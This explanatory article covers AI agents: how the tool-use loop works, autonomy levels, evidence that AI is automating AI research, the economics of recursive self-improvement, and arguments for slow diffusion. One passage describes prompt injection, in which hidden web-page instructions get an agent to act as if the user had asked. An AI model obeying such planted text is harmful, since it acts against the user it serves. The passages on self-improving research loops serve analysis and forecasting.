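# The claimed rapid shift to autonomous AI agents, and whether public understanding and regulation are keeping up

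## What an AI agent is and what is being claimed

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). A person states the goal, and the agent works out the steps with little further input. Most current agents combine a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Many developers, researchers and forecasters believe that agents are arriving fast and that public understanding and regulation are lagging behind.

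The first agents of this kind to attract wide notice were experiments. A developer in Edinburgh posted Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*), and a venture capitalist in Seattle built the similar BabyAGI at about the same time. According to the newsletter article *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025), most users had given up on both by the end of 2023, and the first dependable agent products appeared in the second half of 2024. Large companies brought agents to ordinary subscribers in 2025. Early in 2026, the OpenClaw agents and Moltbook, a social network for agents, drew a new wave of attention.

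### One request, followed through the loop

A traveller might ask a chatbot for a weekend in Lisbon in May, for under 600 euros, with a flight home by Sunday night. The chatbot gives a single answer, which might list some sights, a likely price for the flight and a district to stay in. The traveller then does the searching and paying herself. When OpenAI launched an agent inside ChatGPT, the technology site New Atlas said that the chatbot would write a holiday itinerary, whereas the agent could check the user's calendar, research flights and hotels and book restaurants, with some approvals along the way.

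The agent's work also begins as text, because the underlying model produces text. The scaffold sends the model the traveller's request and a list of available tools. The model first writes a plan: check the calendar, find flights, find a hotel, pay. It then writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and the details to pass to it, in this case the calendar and the month of May. The scaffold carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, for example that only two weekends are free. It then runs the model again on the longer conversation, and the model writes another tool call, a flight search for those two weekends. If the results show that the cheapest return flight lands on Monday morning, the model's next call can look for an earlier one. An agent differs from a conventional script mainly in that nobody had to write an instruction about Monday flights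 in advance.

The loop ends when the goal is met, the user interrupts or the scaffold reaches some limit. Willison (2025), a programmer who has collected definitions of "agent" for years, writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison adds that the loop provides a basic memory, since the model receives the earlier calls and their results each time it runs.

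Developers can also build stopping points into the loop. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent that had, at launch, two kinds of browser, a terminal and connections to services such as Gmail. OpenAI trained the model to ask for permission before an action with real consequences, such as a purchase, and to refuse bank transfers outright. If a website needed a password, the traveller would take over the browser, log in and hand control back.

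The loop can make a mistake more harmful. If a chatbot gets a date wrong, the error has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent that misreads the date can go on to search for the wrong flight and then a hotel to match. Understanding AI attributes the failure of the 2023 experiments to errors that compounded in this way. GPT-4 could usually write a sensible to-do list, but it then made a small mistake early on and got further off course with every step. The loop also exposes the agent to text written by strangers. A web page can contain hidden instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI warned at the launch that a successful attack does more damage when the system can act.

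### What counts as an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and the disagreement is old. Willison quotes a 1994 survey in which the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge passed on a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed his field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI. When Willison asked for definitions on Twitter, he received 211, which he sorted into 13 groups with a model's help. By September 2025 he thought that engineers, at least, had settled on defining an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still finds no standard definition in research and notes that the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents by their results, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them by their mechanism, as systems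 in which a language model directs its own process and tool use.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Willison claims agreement only among people who build with language models. He concedes that the word "agent" still means many things to other people, and that business audiences often use it to mean a replacement for an employee. He objects to that usage because nobody can hold software accountable for its decisions.

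Much of the available data on agents rests on two definitions. One is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models. It defines an agent as any AI system "equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code, calling another program or messaging another agent. The definition is deliberately broad because Anthropic can count individual tool calls but often cannot tell how its customers have built their systems or which requests belong to the same piece of work.

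The other definition comes from a catalogue of 30 commercial products, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled from public documents and correspondence with developers. They decline to propose a definition of their own. They draw instead on earlier work, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), and admit a product only if it passes all four of these tests:

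- Autonomy: it can do most of a task by itself, although it may still need the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: given a high-level objective, it can break the work into parts and reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- Interaction with an environment: it can choose its tools and change things on a computer, as opposed to only reading and talking.
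- Generality: it can cope with vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

To be included in the Index, a product must also be important enough and open enough to the public. The two definitions therefore cover different sets of systems, and percentages from the two sources are not directly comparable. A shop's program that uses a model to look up one order number and then stops would show up in Anthropic's tool calls, but it would fail the Index's tests of goal complexity and generality. An agent that a bank built for its own staff might pass all four tests and still be left out of the Index because the public can't get it.

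### Five levels of autonomy

Systems that everyone would call agents still differ in how much they leave to the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents into five levels according to the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. To illustrate the levels, they run one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through all five with the same model and tools. The Lisbon trip would illustrate the levels equally well.

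| Level | User's role | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The traveller searches and books. The agent suggests search terms or summarises hotel reviews when she asks. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She keeps the choice of hotel and leaves the flights to the agent, and she can take over its work at any moment. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads. It asks whether she cares more about price or departure time, and she sends comments but does not take the controls. |
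| L4 | Approver | The agent picks the flight and the hotel. It returns to her only for a password, for approval to pay or when it gets stuck. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent books everything. She can read its log or switch it off. |

L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user questions at both levels. At L3, it asks the traveller an open question about what she wants from the hotel. At L4, it chooses a hotel and asks her to confirm it. Approval at L4 is one form of what engineers call a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person reviews or approves an action before it takes effect. Feng and colleagues worry that this approval can turn into rubber-stamping. If a user clicks "yes" forty times without reading, a nominally L4 agent is operating close to L5.

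The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and places them in a line of earlier scales that starts with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and includes the levels of driving automation that carmakers use. Staufer and colleagues, whose autonomy test requires at least L2, note that a single chat window may range from L1 to L4, so its user may not realise when a question has led to an action.

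Feng and colleagues' central argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be designed to stop for advice before every step. Their example of a weak but highly autonomous agent is a program that can use only a calculator and works through sums in the background all day, with hardly any power to affect the world. The argument is persuasive, but the test they propose for assigning autonomy levels is hard to reconcile with it. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds increasing human help until the agent reaches a set success rate, and the amount of help determines the level. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to measuring capability. An agent could therefore be rated L5 even if its developer had built it to ask permission at every turn.

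### Capability, deployment and granted autonomy

Public debate often mixes up three things that need separate evidence. Capability is what an agent can do alone under test conditions. Deployment is how many people and organisations use agents, and for what. Granted autonomy is how much freedom those users actually give their agents.

Capability, deployment and granted autonomy can each change without the others. A new model may be able to book a traveller's entire trip to Lisbon, but if the traveller's employer forbids agents on its network, capability has risen and deployment has not. If the employer lifts the ban but requires staff to approve every click, deployment has risen but granted autonomy remains low. Autonomy can then rise with the same software if staff tire of approving clicks and turn off the approval requests.

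Capability tests and usage logs also use different units. A test may express a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and it usually runs without interruptions or real-world consequences. A usage log records how long the agent actually ran, in sessions where it paused for answers and users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable, but argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It calls this difference a "deployment overhang".

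Anthropic also disagrees with Feng and colleagues, who treat an agent's autonomy as mainly the developer's choice. Anthropic argues that it emerges from the model, the product and the user together, since the model may stop to ask a question and the user may switch off the approvals. If the developer fixes the level of autonomy, an outside body can certify a product after a single inspection, but if users can change it with a setting, an inspection before release will miss part of what happens afterwards.

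### Five separate claims

The statement that autonomous agents are arriving quickly while the public and the law fall behind makes four claims: agents are quickly becoming more capable, their use is growing quickly, public understanding is not keeping up, and neither is regulation. A fifth claim in the same debate is that a few companies control the systems. Any of the five could be true while the others are false.

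One claim is that AI agents' capabilities are rising fast. This claim needs to include the kind of task as well as the rate, because fast progress in software engineering, where a computer can check much of the work, may not carry over to negotiating a lease.

Another claim is that use is growing in both of the senses above as models improve, with people deploying more agents and giving them more freedom. Use could stall even as models improve if businesses find agents too unreliable or too hard to supervise. It could also grow without better models, because developers can build new products on existing ones.

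The claim that the public does not understand the shift to AI agents combines three questions: whether people have heard of agents, whether they have accurate beliefs about what agents do, and whether they recognize their own part in supervising them. Someone may use an agent every day without having heard the term, or know the term well and believe it means a chatbot.

The claim that the law is behind is perhaps the loosest of the five. It can mean that no rule exists, that a rule exists but does not yet apply, that it applies but fits agents badly, or that nobody enforces it. An unsigned survey page, *Governance & Regulation*, shows how the argument usually runs. According to the page, earlier rules were written for systems that turn an input into an output for a person to act on, whereas agents act before anyone reviews the result. Because the tasks agents can complete are getting longer,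 the page concludes that systems will have outgrown today's rules by the time those rules take effect. Longer tasks are evidence of greater capability, but a conclusion about law also requires evidence that people are using the new capability and that the rules in question depend on it. A general duty to compensate for harm, for instance, may apply however capable the agent is.

The remaining claim is that a few companies control AI agents. An agent has several layers (the model, the scaffold, the tools and the business that deploys it), and different companies may control each one. A few companies could control the models, where Staufer and colleagues see most of the dependence, while control of the other layers is spread among the many firms that build on them. Control could also be concentrated whether or not agents improve further.

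## The case that the shift is fast

The strongest argument that the shift to autonomous agents is fast has four premises. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out most of it in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, and OpenAI has since published a similar account of its own research.

1. The length of the tasks that agents can complete grows exponentially.
2. Agents are software, so a company that has one capable agent can run thousands of copies side by side.
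3. Agents do a growing share of the work of building new models, and better models do that work faster.
4. Commercial pressure turns each gain in capability into a product.

On the first premise, Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, down from seven in earlier years. That rate, combined with copying, would already make progress fast. Some people expect the pace itself to keep rising because of the third premise, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

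Copying is the easiest of the four to accept. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's researchers and engineers use most, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

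More copies also need more supervision. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October 2026 study by Anthropic of its own workplace. The agents' total hours passed the staff's in March, and by August the interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the people who directed them. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to answer, and setting up and supervising them rose from 10% of interactive sessions to 22% in about six months. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same study, adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week.

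### How the feedback loop works

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model of a given ability with half the computing power. Her company can use the computing power she saved to train a more capable model. Agents running on that model then write code, repair broken training runs and test new ideas, so the company finds the next saving sooner, which in turn benefits the model after that. If agents could carry out the whole cycle without people, AI systems would be designing and building their own successors, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement.

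Most technologies feed back into their own development to some degree, and the effect usually fades. A group of economists and AI researchers, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would not. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even though nobody adds staff or computing power. Write A for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability), Ȧ for the rate at which researchers improve it, and C for the capabilities of the resulting models. The condition is then:

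ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find, so steady growth has required ever more researchers. The product that follows is AI's contribution, the effect of better algorithms on capabilities multiplied by the effect of higher capabilities on the speed of the search for better algorithms.

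In a hypothetical example, the first term is 0.4. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up the search by 0.8%, the product is also 0.4 and the total is 0.8. Agents then help research significantly, but growth still slows unless the company hires people or buys chips. If better agents raise the search speedup from 0.8% to 1.4%, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates even without more people or chips.

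So full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. Cunningham and colleagues answer that it may not if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some input runs short, such as computing power for experiments. They cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, so agents with ten times as many ideas could have to wait for the same chips.

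The loop can also speed up progress briefly and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two equally expensive processes, and agents are good at improving only one. Even if they make that one almost free, the total cost will fall by only about half until somebody improves the other. If the gains stay confined to work that a computer can check, such as optimizing algorithms, AI research could also accelerate without speeding up the shift to agents elsewhere.

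*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will spread. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones over later development cycles. By this account, a company could cross the threshold before any acceleration became visible, or make rapid progress for other reasons without crossing it. Rapid progress alone therefore can't show whether a company has crossed the threshold.

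### What the laboratories measure

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to the company's best-known figure, up from a low single-digit share before the programming agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that its own records can attribute to Claude. The count is probably too low, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The share was above 90% in September, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Rai describes the filing in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

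Although these shares are good evidence of who writes the code, they are weak evidence of who decides what to write. The volume of code is even less informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, the filing reports an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may rest on different averages, but if they are roughly comparable, code per engineer grew fivefold in a single quarter. That growth is probably better evidence of how easy code has become to produce than of the pace of research.

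Staff estimates are lower and just as hard to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an outside review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR is sceptical of surveys like Anthropic's because it has found in its own research that people struggle to give calibrated answers. It also warns that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

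Controlled tests avoid that problem, but they are artificial. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. As Anthropic notes, the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single figure.

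In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic had a group of agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety research. Humans and agents were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. They devised every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

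It is harder to test whether agents can choose problems well. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken an investigation down a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person's next step or the model's was better. It preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the person had room to do better in all of these moments. In another 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is real evidence of progress, but more in catching human mistakes than in setting a research agenda.

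Anthropic tried to summarize the whole picture in September with its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is in the loop. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the two levels that matter most here. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. If a training run kept crashing, an engineer would direct an AL3 agent through each diagnostic test, but would describe the fault to an AL4 agent only once and then check its work.

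Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but its exact size depends on how a Claude model distinguishes close direction from supervision, and nobody outside the company has published a check of that distinction.

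OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A year earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set September 2026 as the deadline for the intern and March 2028 as the deadline for a full "automated AI researcher". The supporting data come from OpenAI's own logs. The median researcher made only modest use of agents in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at the prices that customers pay.

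The intern needs a lot of help. OpenAI used another agent to classify whether its researchers' requests had succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, the researcher in such a session is usually a collaborator or a consultant, far from an observer. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's data as flat. Experiments per researcher did reach a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the record can't be credited to agents alone.

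### The work that people still do

Both companies say that people still choose the research problems, and a sceptic can argue that this choice matters most. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says is the kind of work agents now do well. It also argues that even if Claude never develops good judgment about research, people can each direct far more research if they hand over everything else.

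Anthropic itself raises a problem for the second reply, a rule from computing known as Amdahl's law. If agents do nine tenths of a job instantly, the whole job gets only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as ever. Anthropic has already found that human review of code slows its engineers down. Agents may take over some of that review, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's consumer website, which is useful but leaves many for people to find.

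For these reasons the company treats full recursive self-improvement as one of three possible futures. In the second, the trend stalls because a needed new idea is missing or because chips and electricity run short. The company thinks the third, which lies between these two, is the most likely. In it, AI development becomes substantially automated, but people still set directions and judge results.

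### Whether progress has sped up

Hours, code and ratings measure what goes into research. The third premise also needs evidence that better models are coming out faster and that AI is the cause.

Using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That is a considerable shortfall, because over ten points 9% would compound to about 2.4 times the productivity and 15% to about four times. The researchers conclude that the acceleration isn't self-sustaining at present, but that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon. The 9% figure relies on the kind of self-report that METR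 distrusts, and if engineers exaggerate, the true figure is further below the threshold.

Other assessments from 2026 were similarly restrained. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

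The most important newer evidence is an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed employees and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, or roughly two years' progress in one. The statistical interval for this estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's broader range of uncertainty is 1.3 to 3. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the faster pace and attributed about 80% of the change to the use of AI in research.

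This is the best support for the third premise, because an outside body measured results instead of activity. It is also closer to the cautious assessments than it first appears. If AI accounts for 80% of a speed-up to 1.9 times, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. According to Globaia, a website that summarizes the assessment, METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 mainly because METR included newer models Anthropic had not released.

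The estimate has serious weaknesses, which METR acknowledges. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. The index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. The estimate makes a real acceleration at one company likely, but it can't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because progress can double in speed whether or not it has.

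More data of the same kind would help only up to a point. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. It adds that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### The forecasts so far

The best-known forecast built on the feedback loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a fictional company automates programming early in 2027, uses the resulting agents to automate AI research, and has systems far beyond human ability by the end of that year. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been roughly two thirds as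 fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the events of late 2027 would happen in about the first half of 2029. Slower progress in 2025 hardly refutes the forecast, and METR's estimate suggests that at least one company has moved faster since.

A simpler prediction by Altman did worse. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers did begin to hand real work to agents in 2025, but agents' hours overtook those of human staff only in March 2026 at Anthropic and only in June in OpenAI's research organization. The prediction was about a year early even for two of the places best equipped to fulfil it. Altman's later deadline for an AI research intern fared better, at least by OpenAI's own measurements.

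### From capability to product

Commercial pressure is supposed to spread these gains beyond the laboratory. According to the filing that Rai describes, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount grew a little over fivefold. The company tells investors that its internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". A company has most reason to present the feedback loop as an advantage when it is selling shares, so the wording is weak evidence that the loop is strong, though better evidence of how much money Anthropic is prepared to risk on it. In April 2026, the value of Claude's internal use, at the prices customers pay, overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding share-based pay.

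Competition also discourages companies from slowing down, even when their leaders say they would like to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). By mid-September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had urged a slower pace (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would mostly change which company leads.

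A restriction inside one company can have a similar effect on a small scale. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its new model Astra to more secure research environments, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week its reinforcement-learning teams used 59.2% less computing power on models of Astra's class. Increased use on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

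## The case that the shift will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for a slow shift in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept most of what the laboratories report about their models. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform economies over decades, as electricity and the internet did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a reply to critics from September 2025, they add that they expect gradual effects even if models keep improving quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier pace therefore doesn't by itself refute their forecast.

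### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor took their framework from research on how innovations spread. It separates invention (a new method), innovation (a product that uses the method) and diffusion (people and organisations taking it up). In his July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan splits diffusion in two and applies the resulting four stages to programming.

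| Stage | In software engineering | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Computing power and the supply of new ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents on the models | Making the product reliable and learning from real use |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn how to direct an agent and when to trust it | Habits and learning curves |
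| Adaptation | Firms, jobs and laws change to suit the new tools | Collective decisions, regulation and slow institutions |

A laboratory can speed up the first stage largely on its own. The second already depends on the outside world, as the Knight Institute essay shows by comparing AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive on harder roads, which supplied better data. This took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put vast numbers of half-tested cars on the road. Booking travel is much less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still do customers too much harm for an agent to learn freely by making them. Much of what an agent would need to know about a workplace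 is also unwritten, so some learning has to happen separately in each organisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor sum up the third stage with the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI could offer "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to millions of people at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Adaptation is slower still, and Narayanan says it has not really started even in software engineering. He speculates that if agents learn to write very large, dependable programs, companies might make software for each team instead of buying a product designed for everyone. An industry would need years to reorganize around such a change, even if those agents already existed.

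Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical uses to move slowest. In earlier work they compiled about 50 applications in which organisations make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables. One reason for the caution is that a complex model can pass its tests and then fail badly in use. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Its predictions in testing therefore relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made, which would not help a doctor who had yet to make one.

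These examples concern prediction software, much of it older than today's agents. They are good evidence that institutions move carefully when mistakes can kill, but they don't show how many years institutions will take to adopt agents. The argument is also about organisations that use AI legitimately. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisational adoption before causing harm.

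### The lesson of the electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and gears and belts carried its power through the building. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one, left the rest of the factory as it was, and gained little. The large gains came after they realised that wires could take power wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the machines along a production line in the order of the work. This required new buildings and new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. According to the economic historian Paul David, whom they cite, the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

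Steam's gains also came slowly. The historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy (cited in IMF, 2025). Narayanan applies the lesson to the promise that agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. He compares giving an agent one employee's duties and changing nothing else to bolting an electric motor onto the old belts.

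People who expect a fast shift reply that software agents need no new factories, because an agent can use the same browser, documents and email as the staff, and a company can simply rent more copies. An agent can also rewrite the programs and procedures that stand in its way, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign a factory. Their best evidence comes from coding. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code within fifteen months of Claude Code's release, and Willison says programming with agents took off in 2026 for OpenAI and almost everyone else.

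In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that adoption in the profession has been "exceptionally rapid", but not that the fourth stage has followed. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair. One technology needed forty years, but nothing in the history of factories shows that a technology able to do some of the reorganising itself would need as long.

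### What remains when code is cheap

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why coding agents haven't replaced programmers by dividing the job into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and deliver the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for its failures. Agents have reduced the work in the second layer. The first and third layers require people to understand the customer, the business and the existing code well enough to take responsibility.

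Narayanan estimates that execution was only about a third of the work to begin with. By Amdahl's law, even instant execution would then raise an engineer's output to at most 1.5 times its present level. This ceiling is very uncertain, because the studies that he and Kapoor cite put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time, which implies a maximum between 1.1 and about 2.6 times the present output. A study of 100,000 developers found that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Releases are a crude measure, since one can contain much more than another, but the gap would be hard to explain if writing code had been the main constraint.

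Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) extends the same reasoning to the whole economy. It uses the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer developed in 1993 and named after the brittle seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory holds that any complicated process is limited by its weakest or hardest-to-replace part, so even if software were free, growth would depend on everything that software can't supply.

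One objection is that agents won't stay in the middle layer, since Anthropic already has one that reviews code. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once agents can take over a decision, it no longer gives a company an advantage over its rivals, so people move on to harder decisions. This has happened before in programming, but the theory is hard to test because any decision that agents take over can be said afterwards to have lost its value. They also answer that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. This is partly a recommendation, and companies under competitive pressure may not choose the same way.

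The programmer Addy Osmani (2026) describes the present situation well in *The Factory Model*, where he writes that coding "has changed dramatically" while software engineering, at its core, has not.

### Errors that multiply

Another argument for a slow shift is that an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail at most long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the result, then its chance of completing n steps without error is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and less than 1% for five hundred.

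In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue against language models themselves. A model writes its answer in small pieces, and if each piece has some chance of leading away from every correct answer, the chance of ending with a correct one shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun considers this flaw basic to the design. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the world behaves and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

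The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. A coding agent that runs a faulty program sees an error message and can try again. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%. To repair a mistake, the agent must be able to detect it and undo it. Programming often allows both, because tests expose many faults and programmers keep earlier versions. An agent that books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong weekend may notice at once but be unable to get the money back.

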